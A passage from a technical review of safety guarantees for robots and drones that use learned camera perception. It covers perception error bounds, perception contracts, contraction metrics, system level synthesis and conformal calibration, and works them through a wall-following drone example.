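The constant bound $\bar\epsilon_1$ is the largest error anywhere in the trusted domain $D$. The distance-based bound $\bar\epsilon_2$ starts from the error at the planned point $x^*$ and grows with the tube's radius $r$. Its slope $L_p$ is the fastest rate at which the learning error can change as the vehicle moves. The buffered bound $\bar\epsilon_3$ is the largest error among the training points $x_i$ in or next to the tube, plus a fixed amount that depends on $R$, the greatest distance from any state in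 the domain to the nearest training point.

At the window, the error rises by 0.43 m over 1.1 m, so $L_p$ is about 0.4 m per metre. Let $R$ be 0.15 m, and let the planned flight cover only the first 15 m of the wall. The learning error then has the following bounds, with the window included for comparison.

| Stretch of wall | Tube radius | Constant bound | Distance-based bound | Buffered bound |
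|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 m | 0.1 m | 0.50 m | 0.11 m | 0.13 m |
| First 15 m | 0.3 m | 0.50 m | 0.19 m | 0.13 m |
| At the window | 0.3 m | 0.50 m | 0.62 m | 0.56 m |

The constant bound applies the peak error at the window to the whole wall, and the resulting 0.50 m uses up most of the 0.8 m of clearance even without wind. The distance-based bound is the tightest in a narrow tube, but it grows with the tube's radius even where the real error is constant. The buffered bound avoids this growth and gives 0.13 m for a tube 0.3 m in radius. Adding 0.02 m for sensor noise gives the example's 0.15 m. At the window, the constant bound is the best of the three because the other two add a margin to an error that is already at its peak.

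The window still affects the error bound for the rest of the wall through $L_p$. On plain brick the error might change by only 0.05 m per metre, and using that slope there would shrink the buffer from 0.06 m to less than 0.01 m. Estimating the slope separately for each stretch of wall gives a tighter bound but leaves less data for each estimate.

Chou and colleagues also assume noiseless training images, which are easy to produce in the simulations they used. Noise in real recordings would inflate the slopes between nearby images, as it did for the disturbance.

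### The virtual sensor

The idea of bounding perception error by distance from the data comes from Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*. They treat the camera and the network together as a "virtual sensor", which returns part of the state with an error of known size. If $x_d$ is a training point and $S$ limits how fast the error changes around it, then the error at a nearby state $x$ satisfies

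$$\|e(x)\| \le \|e(x_d)\| + S\,\|x - x_d\|$$

To estimate $S$, they collect a second set of images packed densely around each training point and take the steepest slope they observe. They add a margin for the gaps between samples, which shrinks as the samples get denser. The margin is valid only if the steepest slope does not occur arbitrarily close to the training point, which they have to assume.

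The guarantee holds only near the training data, and the vehicle stays near the data only if its perception is good enough. Dean and colleagues break this circle with a second inequality. Suppose that without perception errors the vehicle would stray at most $a$ from the training points, and that its controller turns a perception error of size $\|e\|$ into an extra displacement of at most $\Phi\|e\|$. If $e_0$ is the largest error at any training point, substituting one inequality into the other gives

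$$\|e\| \le \frac{e_0 + S a}{1 - S\Phi}$$

This requires $S\Phi$ to be less than 1 and the displacement to stay within the radius for which $S$ is valid. For the wall drone, $\Phi$ is 1, because a steady error of 0.1 m displaces it by 0.1 m. If its perception error grew by more than a metre per metre of displacement, a small displacement would cause a larger error, which would cause a still larger displacement, and no finite bound would follow. Dean and colleagues constructed error functions for which a controller that violates the condition is unstable, so no weaker condition of this kind can cover every case.

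The experiments used synthetic images of a moving white circle and dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The CARLA experiments compared a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images with a feature-matching method that had about 200 reference images. Across 200 runs for each setting, controllers designed with the condition stayed close to the training data, while standard controllers designed without it drifted away until perception failed. The simulated vehicle moved like a simple mass on a plane, with known linear dynamics, so the results are better evidence for the perception bound than for how the controllers would drive a car.

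Collecting enough data is expensive. Dean and Recht analyze a perception map that averages the positions of the training images most similar to the current one. A bandwidth sets how similar an image must be to count. A narrow bandwidth leaves few images to average, so noise in their position labels matters more, while a wide one mixes in images from too far away. With the best compromise, the performance lost by using the learned map shrinks with the number of samples $T$ in proportion to

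$$T^{-1/(p+4)}$$

where $p$ is the number of dimensions of the state that affect the image. Halving the loss takes $2^{p+4}$ times as many samples. The factor is 32 when only sideways position matters, 128 for position in space and 1,024 for position and orientation together. The number of pixels does not enter the exponent. A limit at every point is therefore feasible for a drone that moves along one wall and much harder for one that flies freely through a building.

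### Where images stop being smooth

All of these bounds assume that a small movement of the vehicle changes the perception error only a little. This assumption depends on others about the scene. Dean and Recht require each camera pose to produce a distinct image, which they consider reasonable where there are enough visual features. A blank wall has no such features, and a row of identical windows looks much the same from several places. Dean and colleagues also treat the image as a fixed function of the state, so a drone that returns to the same spot captures the same image.

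The assumption that $\epsilon$ depends only on the state fails most easily when the lighting changes. If the sun comes out, the image changes even though the drone has not moved, and $\epsilon$ can change with it. Chou and colleagues allow the image to depend on external parameters such as the positions of obstacles, but the planner has to know their values. Dean and colleagues note that their results extend to image changes with a bounded effect on the estimate, such as random pixel noise or small occlusions. The effect of glare that washes out every useful feature is not bounded in this way.

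An occlusion can also make the error jump, since moving a few centimetres past a pillar may reveal or hide the one marker used to locate the drone. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that feature matching may also not be smooth when it fails, although they saw no such failure with their robust controller.

A fixed occlusion is manageable if the data include it. In *VISION-SLS* (2026), a simulated car drives under an overhead camera, with a nearly opaque patch in the middle of the driving area. The error bound, a polynomial in the car's state, rises under the patch, and the planner routes the car around it. A baseline planner that treats the estimates as exact drives straight through the patch, and its tube widens.

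### Perception contracts

A perception contract deals with light and weather explicitly. It specifies, for each true state, a set of estimates that the perception module may return, and the range of surroundings in which this holds. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two properties of it:

- **Conformance:** in every state and surrounding within the stated range, the module's estimate lies inside the set.
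- **Correctness:** the vehicle meets its safety requirement whichever estimates from the set it receives.

A larger set makes conformance easier to satisfy and correctness harder. In practice nobody can check conformance everywhere, so Li, Yang and colleagues settle for a fraction of readings. If a fraction $\hat q$ of $n$ random samples conforms, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true fraction is at least

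$$\hat q - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a gap of one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, $n$ must be about 34,500. Strictly, the formula applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, and Li, Yang and colleagues fit theirs to the samples. With tens of thousands of samples and a simple fit, this probably makes little difference.

Their algorithm starts with the full range of lighting and learns a contract from labeled images. It then calculates every state the vehicle could reach if its estimates satisfied the contract. If any of these states are unsafe, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, discards the lighting conditions in which perception was worst, and tries again. It stops when all reachable states are safe or when it finds starting positions from which the vehicle is certain to leave the safe region.

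They first applied the algorithm to a simulated camera-guided aircraft landing that began 2.3 km out on a 3° glide slope. A network found key points on the runway, and conventional geometry turned these into the aircraft's position and attitude. After 12 rounds the algorithm produced a contract with 92.4% conformance, against a target of 90%. All 30 test landings under the remaining lighting conditions met the safety requirement, but 8 of 10 under the discarded conditions did not. Some of the discarded conditions were surprising. Perception failed in near-normal ambient light when the sun stood at certain angles, because glare hid the key points, yet at the same angles the sun helped perception in dim light.

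The 30 successful landings are better evidence than the proof, which assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract. In the test landings, 98.6% of estimates did, but each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, so an average of about 14 per landing did not. One aircraft left its calculated reachable region but still landed safely.

In their other study, Li, Yang and colleagues simulated a drone flying through racing gates in varying fog and darkness. Perception was so sensitive to these conditions that they lowered the target to 70%. After 23 refinements, the contract covered only mild fog and moderate dimming. The drone completed all 20 test flights within that range and violated the requirement in 19 of 20 outside it. Its perception software also used earlier images, so the error depended on the route as well as the current state. The team therefore sampled images along the planned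 route, and the contract may not hold on a different one.

A contract of this kind starts from the true state, which is unavailable in flight. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) instead map each estimate to a set that should contain the true state. They tested this on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a target box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. The perception module was a standard marker detector, so only the contract was learned. A small network trained on 5,000 recordings produced an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. Training penalized ellipsoids that missed the pad or were larger than necessary.

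If the ellipsoid fitted inside the target box, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it moved closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, while a baseline that acted on its first measurement failed in 9. Much of the gain may come from measuring again at closer range, and a baseline that always did so would have been a harder test. However, the learned ellipsoid indicates when another measurement is needed.

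The quadcopter's contract was accurate only for the camera settings used in training. Most of the perception error came from a delay between the camera and the motion-capture system that supplied the quadcopter's own position. With the delay used in training, the ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of test measurements. This rose to 11.05% as Sun and colleagues lengthened the camera's image buffer from one frame to five. The evidence for the contract's accuracy comes mainly from these measured rates. Sun and colleagues also prove a theorem about the miss rate, but it includes a term that grows with the number of network parameters relative to the number of recordings, and with roughly 11,000 parameters and 5,000 recordings it probably guarantees nothing useful.

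*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also works backwards from the vehicle's observations. It infers every state consistent with them and chooses a control action for the riskiest one. Its contract also relies on an empirical check of conformance, because the perception software and its dependence on the surroundings are too complex to analyze directly.

### Errors that depend on the viewpoint

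Several recent methods let the bound vary with the view. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) assumes that perception noise is smaller near the training data, as in the virtual sensor. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) divides the state space into regions and computes a separate bound for each from the largest error in each recorded run. The regions share the permitted failure probability, so a finer division leaves less for each region and requires more data.

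Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, show how much the choice of regions can matter. In their simulation, one wheeled robot follows another around an oval track and must keep it in view. The follower estimates the leader's position well near the center of the image and much worse near the edge, where it is also closest to losing sight of the leader. They divide the view into three regions by distance from its limits. They set a bound for each region by conformal prediction, which uses a high-ranking error from recorded runs as the bound. They allow the error to exceed the bound with probability 1% near the edge, 10% in the middle region and 45% near the center, where a mistake does little harm.

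The follower kept the leader in view in 95 of 100 trials. With a single bound calibrated near the edge, it succeeded in 73, because the margin was so large that the controller often had no permissible command left. With a single bound calibrated near the center, it succeeded in 23, and a controller that made no allowance for perception error succeeded in 4. Suganda and Hu did not test a single bound calibrated on all regions together, which might have done better than either of these single bounds. Adding their three failure probabilities leaves a guaranteed success rate of 44%, far below the observed rate, because they count every violation of a bound as a lost leader, even a violation near the center of the image.

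A racing car on an unfamiliar track may have an accurate estimate of its own position and still be wrong about where the road goes. Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Perception-Based Control for Autonomous Racing*, simulate miniature cars that estimate the track's centerline from camera and depth images. Their controller uses a set of possible roads instead of a numerical bound. It randomly varies the curvature of the estimated line and keeps the variants that stay within 10 cm of it. It then looks for one sequence of commands that would keep the car on the estimated road and on several of the most different variants.

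With the estimate alone, the car strayed up to 22.6 cm from the true centerline, on a track that extends 25 cm to each side. Planning for five possible lines reduced this to 21.1 cm, and planning for ten to 17.6 cm. The estimates were about equally accurate in all three cases, so the improvement came from the controller. The method has no stated coverage, because ten sampled lines cannot represent every road within 10 cm of the estimate. Trisovic and colleagues took the 10 cm from the largest errors in earlier runs on the same two tracks, and they left out occlusions and changes in lighting.

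## Combining the two errors into a bound on tracking error

The drone beside the wall has a position error of at most 0.15 m and a drift of at most 0.3 m/s. From these limits and the drone's equation of motion, we can calculate a bound on the tracking error by hand. The calculation requires more mathematics for vehicles with more complicated motion, but the resulting bound has the same structure.

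### Solving the wall example

With gain $k$, position error $e$ and drift $w$, the drone's displacement $y$ from its line changes at the rate

$$\dot{y} = -k\,(y + e) + w$$

Moving the term $-ky$ to the left and multiplying both sides by $\exp(kt)$ makes the left side a single derivative:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\exp(kt)\,y\big) = \exp(kt)\,(w - k e)$$

Integrating from the start of the flight to time $t$ then gives

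$$y(t) = \exp(-kt)\,y(0) + \int_0^t \exp\!\big(-k(t-s)\big)\,\big(w(s) - k\,e(s)\big)\,ds$$

The displacement is a weighted sum of all the pushes so far, and older pushes count for less. With $k = 2$, a push from one second ago has 14% of its original weight. Write $\bar e$ and $\bar w$ for the limits on the two errors. In the worst case both errors act at full strength in the same direction throughout the flight, so the second bracket has size $\bar w + k\bar e$. The weights add up to $(1 - \exp(-kt))/k$, and therefore

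$$|y(t)| \le \exp(-kt)\,|y(0)| + \big(1 - \exp(-kt)\big)\left(\bar e + \frac{\bar w}{k}\right)$$

The first term is what remains of any initial error, which is zero for a drone that starts on the line. The second term rises towards 0.15 + 0.3/2 = 0.30 m. The drone therefore keeps at least 0.50 m of its 0.80 m clearance.

No smaller bound would be correct. Suppose the wind blows towards the wall at the full 0.3 m/s and the camera's position estimate is 0.15 m too far from the wall. The drone drifts towards the wall until it is 0.30 m off its line. At that point the measured error, which the onboard log records, is 0.15 m, half the true error. The controller therefore commands 0.30 m/s away from the wall, which exactly cancels the wind, so the drone stays where it is.

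Most flights stay far from this case because it requires both errors to last. A half-second gust adds 0.095 m instead of 0.15 m. A camera error that switches between +0.15 m and −0.15 m every tenth of a second moves the drone by only 1.5 cm. But limiting an error's size does not limit how long it lasts, and a camera error caused by a shadow may last as long as the drone hovers there.

### What a higher gain can and cannot do

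Doubling the gain to 4 halves the wind term but does not change the perception term, so the bound falls from 0.30 m to 0.225 m. A higher gain makes the drone resist the wind more strongly, but also follow a wrong estimate more closely.

| Gain (per second) | Perception term | Wind term | Bound | Velocity command from a 0.15 m camera error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 0.15 m/s |
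| 2 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m/s |
| 4 | 0.15 m | 0.075 m | 0.225 m | 0.60 m/s |
| 8 | 0.15 m | 0.038 m | 0.19 m | 1.20 m/s |

From a gain of 4, even an infinite gain would save only another 0.075 m. Halving the camera error would save just as much.

Delay is one reason designers cannot raise the gain freely. If the camera and its network take 0.1 s to produce an estimate, the controller corrects for where the drone was 0.1 s ago. Such a loop starts to overshoot when the gain times the delay exceeds about 0.37, and its swings grow without limit when the product exceeds $\pi/2$. With a delay of 0.1 s, these thresholds correspond to gains of 3.7 and 15.7 per second. The 0.30 m bound still holds at a gain of 2, but at a gain of 4 the drone overshoots slightly and the 0.225 m figure is a little too low.

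Noise and the motors also impose limits. The last column of the table gives the sideways velocity that the controller commands in response to camera error alone. If the error fluctuates rapidly, so does the command, and the drone has to tilt back and forth to follow it. Tilting takes time, which adds further delay. In a strong enough wind, the drone reaches its maximum tilt, after which a higher gain makes no difference.

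Simulations by Colombo and colleagues left out state-estimation noise, so they show the wind term almost in isolation. Under their moderate disturbance, the position error at the end of the flight was 0.116 m with the lowest gains and 0.060 m with position gains 1.8 times as high. The error therefore fell roughly in inverse proportion to the gain, as $\bar w/k$ does, which would give 0.064 m. During the first three seconds, the higher gains made the thrust change about a third faster and the torques about 40% faster. The simulations also left out motor limits and the time steps of a digital controller, so they understate the drawbacks of high gain on a real drone.

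### Distances that always shrink

The wall drone takes up its commanded velocity at once, so a single number describes its error. A real drone also has a velocity and a tilt, and its displacement can grow before it shrinks. Suppose that the drone controls its sideways acceleration instead, according to

$$\dot{p} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = -4p - 4v$$

where $p$ is its displacement and $v$ its sideways velocity. If a knock leaves it on the line but moving at 1 m/s, its displacement rises from zero to 0.18 m over the next half second before it falls. Displacement alone therefore has no constant rate of decay. The combined quantity

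$$d = \sqrt{p^2 + (v + 2p)^2}$$

does shrink at every moment, at a rate of at least 1.5 per second, whatever the starting state. Since $p$ can never exceed $d$, a bound on $d$ also bounds the displacement.

A contraction metric extends this idea to nonlinear vehicles. It assigns each state $x$ a symmetric matrix $M(x)$ with positive eigenvalues, which gives a small displacement $\delta$ the length $\sqrt{\delta^\top M(x)\,\delta}$. The distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them, measured this way. The contraction rate $\lambda$ now applies to this distance instead of the tracking error itself. In the example, $M$ is the constant matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$.

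The engineer computes the metric once for all reference trajectories in the region where it is valid, so a planner can check thousands of candidate paths without repeating the calculation. To find a metric, the engineer has to check only the directions in which the controls cannot push directly, because the controller can handle the others. Chou and colleagues do this with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This method works for vehicles with polynomial equations and up to about twelve state variables. During operation, their controller chooses the smallest correction that shrinks the distance at the required rate.

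With a disturbance of at most $\bar w$, the metric distance settles below $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\bar w/\lambda$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the metric. This is the wall example's bound $\bar w/k$, multiplied by a factor for the change of units. Converting back to ordinary distance can increase the bound much more. The states within a fixed metric distance form an ellipsoid, and in its longest direction the conversion divides by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue, which for the example's matrix means multiplying by 2.4.

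### Two coupled inequalities

With an imperfect state estimate there are two distances to follow. Let $d_c$ be the distance between the vehicle and its reference state, measured in the controller's metric, and $d_e$ the distance between the vehicle and its own estimate, measured in a second metric made for the estimator. The central result of Chou and colleagues is a pair of inequalities:

$$\dot{d}_c \le -\lambda_c\, d_c + L\, d_e + a_c\,\bar w$$

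$$\dot{d}_e \le -\lambda_e\, d_e + a_e\,\bar w + g\,\bar e$$

In the first inequality, $-\lambda_c d_c$ is the controller's correction and $a_c\bar w$ is the direct effect of the disturbance. The term $L\,d_e$ is how much estimation error can worsen the correction, where the coupling $L$ is the most it can worsen per unit of estimation error.

Chou and colleagues set $L$ by measuring how far the actual command is from the nearest one that would bring the vehicle back quickly enough. If the actual command is itself adequate, the wrong estimate has done no harm. Comparing the actual command with the one the controller would have given if it knew the true state would overstate the harm, since many different commands are adequate.

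In the second inequality, $-\lambda_e d_e$ is the rate at which new measurements correct the estimate. The disturbance appears again as $a_e\bar w$ because the estimator predicts motion between measurements using a model that omits the disturbance. A gust therefore moves the vehicle and adds error to the estimate. The last term is the perception error, from sensor noise and learning, multiplied by a factor $g$ that reflects how closely the estimator follows the camera.

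The wall drone is a special case with no separate estimator, so $d_e$ is the camera error, which is at most 0.15 m. Its coupling $L$ and contraction rate $\lambda_c$ both equal the gain $k$, so $L/\lambda_c$ is 1 and the perception term does not depend on the gain.

If the limit on perception error grows with the distance from the plan, the second inequality gains a term in $d_c$, and each distance feeds the other. At the wall, the distance-based bound for the first 15 m was 0.07 m plus 0.4 times the tube's radius. Adding 0.02 m for noise and 0.15 m for wind gives

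$$r = 0.07 + 0.4\,r + 0.02 + 0.15$$

so the radius is 0.40 m. With the buffered bound it is 0.30 m.

### Where a car's tracking error comes from

Chou and colleagues give most of the constants for their simulated car, whose state consists of position, heading and speed. The controller contracts at 2.5 per second and the estimator at 0.6 per second. The coupling is 3.28 and the disturbance is at most 0.05. The largest eigenvalues of the two metrics are 1 and 5.44, which makes $a_c$ equal to 1 and $a_e$ equal to 2.33. With a perfect perception module, so that $\bar e$ is zero, the two distances settle at

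$$d_e = \frac{2.33 \times 0.05}{0.6} = 0.194, \qquad d_c = \frac{0.05 + 3.28 \times 0.194}{2.5} = 0.275$$

Only 0.020 of the 0.275 comes from the disturbance pushing the car directly. The other 0.255, or 93%, comes through the estimator, even though the camera makes no errors in this calculation. The estimator takes more than a second to halve an error, while the controller takes about 0.3 seconds, so the controller acts on estimation errors well before the estimator corrects them.

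A more aggressive controller would barely reduce the bound. If doubling $\lambda_c$ also doubled the coupling, as it does for the wall drone, the bound would fall only from 0.275 to 0.265. Doubling the estimator's rate, with everything else unchanged, would cut it to 0.147. In practice, though, a faster estimator has to follow the camera more closely, which raises $g$ and lets more perception error into the estimate.

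The bound also changes during the drive. Chou and colleagues start with distances of at most 0.2 for tracking and 0.1 for estimation. The tracking bound falls to 0.18 in the first half second, then rises to 0.23 after two seconds and 0.27 after five as the estimation error grows. A planner that used the initial value throughout would underestimate the tube's size for most of the drive.

These distances are measured in the controller's metric. For the car, the metric's smallest eigenvalue is 0.07, so a metric distance of 0.275 can correspond to a Euclidean distance of up to 1.04 in the state space. That figure combines metres, radians and metres per second, and the tube is narrower in other directions, but it is still large for a car that drives among obstacles in an area 5 m wide.

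### Trials with a car, a drone and a robot arm

The planner computes both tubes for each stretch of a candidate path. It rejects the stretch if the tracking tube touches an obstacle, if the vehicle or its estimate could leave the trusted domain, or if either distance could exceed the range in which the coupling constant is valid.

Chou and colleagues tested two planners besides the full method, each in 150 trials with a car and 150 with a drone. The planner that ignored estimation error had 60 violations with the car and 142 with the drone, which moved in a vertical plane. With the planner that skipped the checks on the trusted domain, the car left its tracking tube in 90 trials and the drone in 61. The full method had no violations with either vehicle.

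All three planners used the same controller and estimator, so their results differed because of the paths they chose. In one crash, the plan ignored the trusted domain and took the car to positions outside the range of the training images. The perception error rose, the estimate diverged, and the car followed it. On average, the car's final tracking error was 18% of its initial error under the full method and 17 times its initial error under the planner that ignored the domain, though a few extreme runs account for much of the latter average.

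There were no violations in 150 independent trials, so the true failure rate is below 2% with 95% confidence, but only for conditions like those simulated. The simulated vehicles had exactly the dynamics the method assumed, and disturbances stayed within the assumed limit. The trials therefore test the inequalities and the constants estimated from data, but not how often a real car would stay within the assumptions.

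In a further experiment, the planner used the estimation tube as a goal. A simulated robot arm held a rubber duck in an unknown orientation and had to determine each of its three angles to within 0.1 radians from camera images. Planned motions towards better views achieved this in all 100 trials, while keeping the arm still for the same time achieved it in 7. A planner that ignored the trusted domain succeeded in 79 trials, and in one of its failures the arm moved so close to the camera that the duck left the image.

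### Lyapunov functions with a learned disturbance model

A Lyapunov function is an older way to bound an error. It is a number $V$ that is zero when the tracking error is zero, positive otherwise, and falls along every undisturbed motion. Contraction compares any two motions with each other, whereas a Lyapunov function for tracking follows only the difference from the reference. Colombo and colleagues combine one with a Gaussian process that predicts the disturbance and cancels most of it. Let $q$ be the difference between the actual and reference states, and $\bar\rho$ the limit on the error left after cancellation. Their assumptions about $V$ give

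$$\dot{V} \le -c_1\,\|q\|^2 + c_2\,\bar\rho\,\|q\|$$

where $c_1$ measures how fast $V$ falls without a disturbance and $c_2$ how steeply $V$ rises with the error. $V$ falls whenever $\|q\|$ is larger than $c_2\bar\rho/c_1$. They require a tolerance of at least twice this value, to make sure that $V$ falls at a definite rate outside it.

For the wall drone with a perfect camera, $V = y^2$ gives $c_1 = 4$ and $c_2 = 2$. With a drift of 0.3 m/s, $V$ decreases whenever $|y|$ exceeds 0.15 m, which is the exact error bound, but the theorem guarantees only 0.30 m. The advantage of this approach is that more flight data reduces $\bar\rho$, so the engineer can meet the same tolerance with a lower gain.

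For vehicles with more than one state variable, the theorem's bound is tighter than its proof justifies. The proof shows that $V$ decreases at the edge of a ball of the tolerated radius, but this does not guarantee that the error stays in the ball, because $V$ can decrease while the error grows, as the accelerating drone's displacement does after a knock. The error is only guaranteed to stay within a level set of $V$, which can extend beyond the ball by a factor of the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix in $V$. With the accelerating drone's $d^2$ as $V$, this factor is 5.8. The correction is easy, but it could make the guarantee for a tolerance of 0.1 m too loose to be of much use.

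The proof also treats the leftover disturbance as proportional to the prediction error, which assumes the motors can immediately cancel any predicted force. But a drone must tilt before it can push sideways, so some of the sideways force remains for a moment even when the prediction is perfect. The analysis assumes that the drone knows its own state. An engineer whose drone estimates its state with a camera would have to add a term like $L\,d_e$.

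### Bounds from a pursuit game

FaSTrack, the pursuit method described earlier, computes a controller along with the tracking error bound instead of starting from a fixed controller. It uses a grid of relative positions and velocities between the vehicle and the planner's simplified model. For each grid point, it calculates the largest distance that can develop between the two from that state. The smallest of these values is the tracking error bound, and the table of values also gives the optimal command for each relative state.

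Because the controller is optimal, no other controller can achieve a smaller bound under the same assumptions. With a perfect camera and a maximum sideways speed of 1 m/s, the optimal wall drone would counter a 0.3 m/s drift at full speed as soon as it left the line, and its bound would be zero. This bound requires knowing the exact relative state. The controller effectively has infinite gain, so camera noise would make the drone switch between full speed left and full speed right.

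The grid also takes a lot of computation. With 100 points per dimension, a grid over three relative dimensions has a million points, and a grid over six has a trillion. For large models, engineers have to split the problem into smaller parts or use another representation.

Li and colleagues replace the grid with the learned function $V$ described earlier. Once the tracking error is inside the region $V \le 1$, it stays there. They enclose this region in an ellipsoid and train $V$, the controller and the ellipsoid together to make the ellipsoid as small as possible. The controller's commands are poor early in training, so the loss includes a term that encourages it to imitate a conventional controller that repeatedly optimizes the next few moments of motion.

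They also require $V$ to decrease everywhere outside the region, whereas some earlier methods required this only on the boundary. This helps training, because training points almost never land exactly on a boundary but many land outside it. It also ensures that an error that starts outside the region moves towards it. For the wall drone with a perfect camera, $V = (y/0.16)^2$ would pass the test, because at 0.16 m the drone corrects at 0.32 m/s, slightly faster than the wind pushes it.

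Unlike sum-of-squares methods, this approach does not need polynomial equations. However, the solver searches for counterexamples only in a region chosen in advance, so the guarantee no longer applies if a gust pushes the vehicle out of that region.

### Designing the response to every push

System level synthesis bounds the error by adding up the effect of each push separately. Suppose the wall drone's controller acts every 0.1 s. Wind at full strength for one step moves the drone 0.03 m, of which 0.024 m remains after the next step, then 0.019 m, and so on. These remainders add up to 0.15 m, which is the wind term again. A full-strength camera error also moves the drone 0.03 m per step and also adds up to 0.15 m. In general, the tube's radius at step $t$ is

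$$r_t = \sum_{s \le t} \big( |\Phi^w_{t,s}|\,\bar w_s + |\Phi^e_{t,s}|\,\bar e_s \big)$$

where $\Phi^w_{t,s}$ is the effect at step $t$ of a unit of disturbance at step $s$, and $\Phi^e_{t,s}$ is the same for a perception error.

The designer chooses the responses $\Phi$ directly, then computes the controller's gains from them. For a linear vehicle, the radius and the safety limits are convex in the responses but not in the gains, so a computer can reliably find the best responses. The resulting controller uses the whole history of measurements instead of only the latest estimate.

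*VISION-SLS* extends this approach to nonlinear vehicles and camera images. A pretrained, general-purpose image network converts each 512 by 512 image into features, which a small learned network reduces to a few numbers that should depend linearly on the vehicle's state. The optimizer linearizes the motion around a trial path, improves the path and the responses, and repeats. Since $\bar e_s$ depends on the path's position at step $s$, the optimizer can narrow the tube by moving the path to places where the camera works well.

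The evaluation compares the full method with two simpler ones: one that plans as if the camera were perfect and adds tubes afterwards, and one that seeks good views but leaves no safety margin. Each method was tested in 750 simulated runs of each task. The percentages are the shares of runs that violated a constraint.

| Task | Full method | Perfect camera assumed | No margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, better sensing in one area | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
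| Car under an overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Drone with an onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid robot, backflip, no camera | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The safety margin contributed most to preventing violations. Without it, violations were common in every task and almost universal for the drone and the humanoid. Planning for good views helped less. It only shrank the tube for the drone, and it made no difference for the humanoid, whose sensors were equally accurate in every state.

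The car exceeded the bound in 12 runs (1.6%), whereas a valid bound would allow none. Two shortcuts may explain these violations. The fitted limit on perception error covered at most 99% of test images, so some errors exceeded it. The implementation also omits the error from approximating curved motion with linear equations, although the theory includes it. The stated justification is that the tubes held in the experiments without this term, but those experiments therefore do not test the full guarantee.

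### Tightness, computing time and hardware

The table below compares the methods on the wall drone. Its third column gives each method's bound for a 0.3 m/s drift and a perfect camera. The gain is 2 except in the pursuit game, which computes its own controller.

| Method | Allows for estimation error | Bound from wind alone | When the computing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction metrics | Yes | 0.15 m | Metric before the flight, tube with each plan |
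| Lyapunov function with a Gaussian process | No | 0.30 m | Before the flight and after each batch of new data |
| Pursuit game | No | 0 m | Before the flight, on a grid |
| Learned tracking error bound | No | Just over 0.15 m | Before the flight, by training |
| System level synthesis | Yes | 0.15 m | With each plan |

On a vehicle with more state variables, the differences depend mostly on the shape of the tube. A contraction metric or a single ellipsoid has to suit every maneuver in its domain. System level synthesis fits a separate tube to each plan, so the tube can usually be tighter, but the method has to recompute it whenever the plan changes.

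*VISION-SLS* took 3.6 seconds to plan 4.5 seconds of driving for the simulated car, and 5.6 seconds to plan 5.3 seconds of flight for the drone. That is too slow for a vehicle that has to replan around a moving obstacle. Planning a 0.6-second backflip for the humanoid, which has 59 state variables, took 3.2 hours. Most of that time was spent optimizing the path, which faster software could shorten. The method of Chou and colleagues took 2.5 minutes per plan for the car and 6 minutes for the drone, with unoptimized code. Once a plan is ready, both methods compute control commands quickly. A bound from a pursuit game or from training takes longer to prepare, but then the planner only has to look up a fixed shape.

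There is little evidence from real vehicles for the methods that combine both errors. Chou and colleagues worked only in simulation and describe transfer to real images as an open problem. The *VISION-SLS* hardware test used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot that steered through an office by its own camera at no more than 0.4 m/s. It stayed in its tubes and avoided the furniture in all three runs, but three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate. The perception limit was also the same everywhere in this test, so the robot gained nothing by seeking better views.

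Knuth and colleagues' flights and drives were more extensive, but their tubes accounted for only the disturbance. No real drone in these studies flew through wind using estimates from its own camera, so the evidence for a combined bound on a drone comes from simulation.

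## Calibrating the bounds on recorded data

The tube beside the wall has a radius of 0.30 m only if the camera error stays within 0.15 m and the drift within 0.3 m/s. Extreme value theory can supply such limits, but it relies on a fitted curve beyond the range of the data. Conformal prediction instead sorts the recorded errors and takes one of the largest as the bound, and its guarantee holds for any error distribution. An engineer can apply it to the camera error, the disturbance, or the tracking error directly.

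### From 99 flights to a bound

Split conformal prediction, the usual form of the method, starts by dividing the recordings into two sets. The engineer trains the learned components on one set and keeps the other as the calibration set. Finding the bound then takes four steps:

1. Choose a score, a single number that measures the size of the error in one case.
2. Compute the score for each of the $n$ cases in the calibration set.
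3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ as the bound, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of failure and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the engineer flies the wall drone 99 times past the first 15 m of the wall, with the same controller and in mean winds of up to 5 m/s. An instrument on the ground measures the drone's true position, and the score of a flight is its largest tracking error. The five largest scores are 0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23 and 0.26 m. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is the 95th smallest score, since 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95, which gives 0.19 m. The next flight stays within 0.19 m of its line with a probability of at least 95%, even though four of the recorded flights did not.

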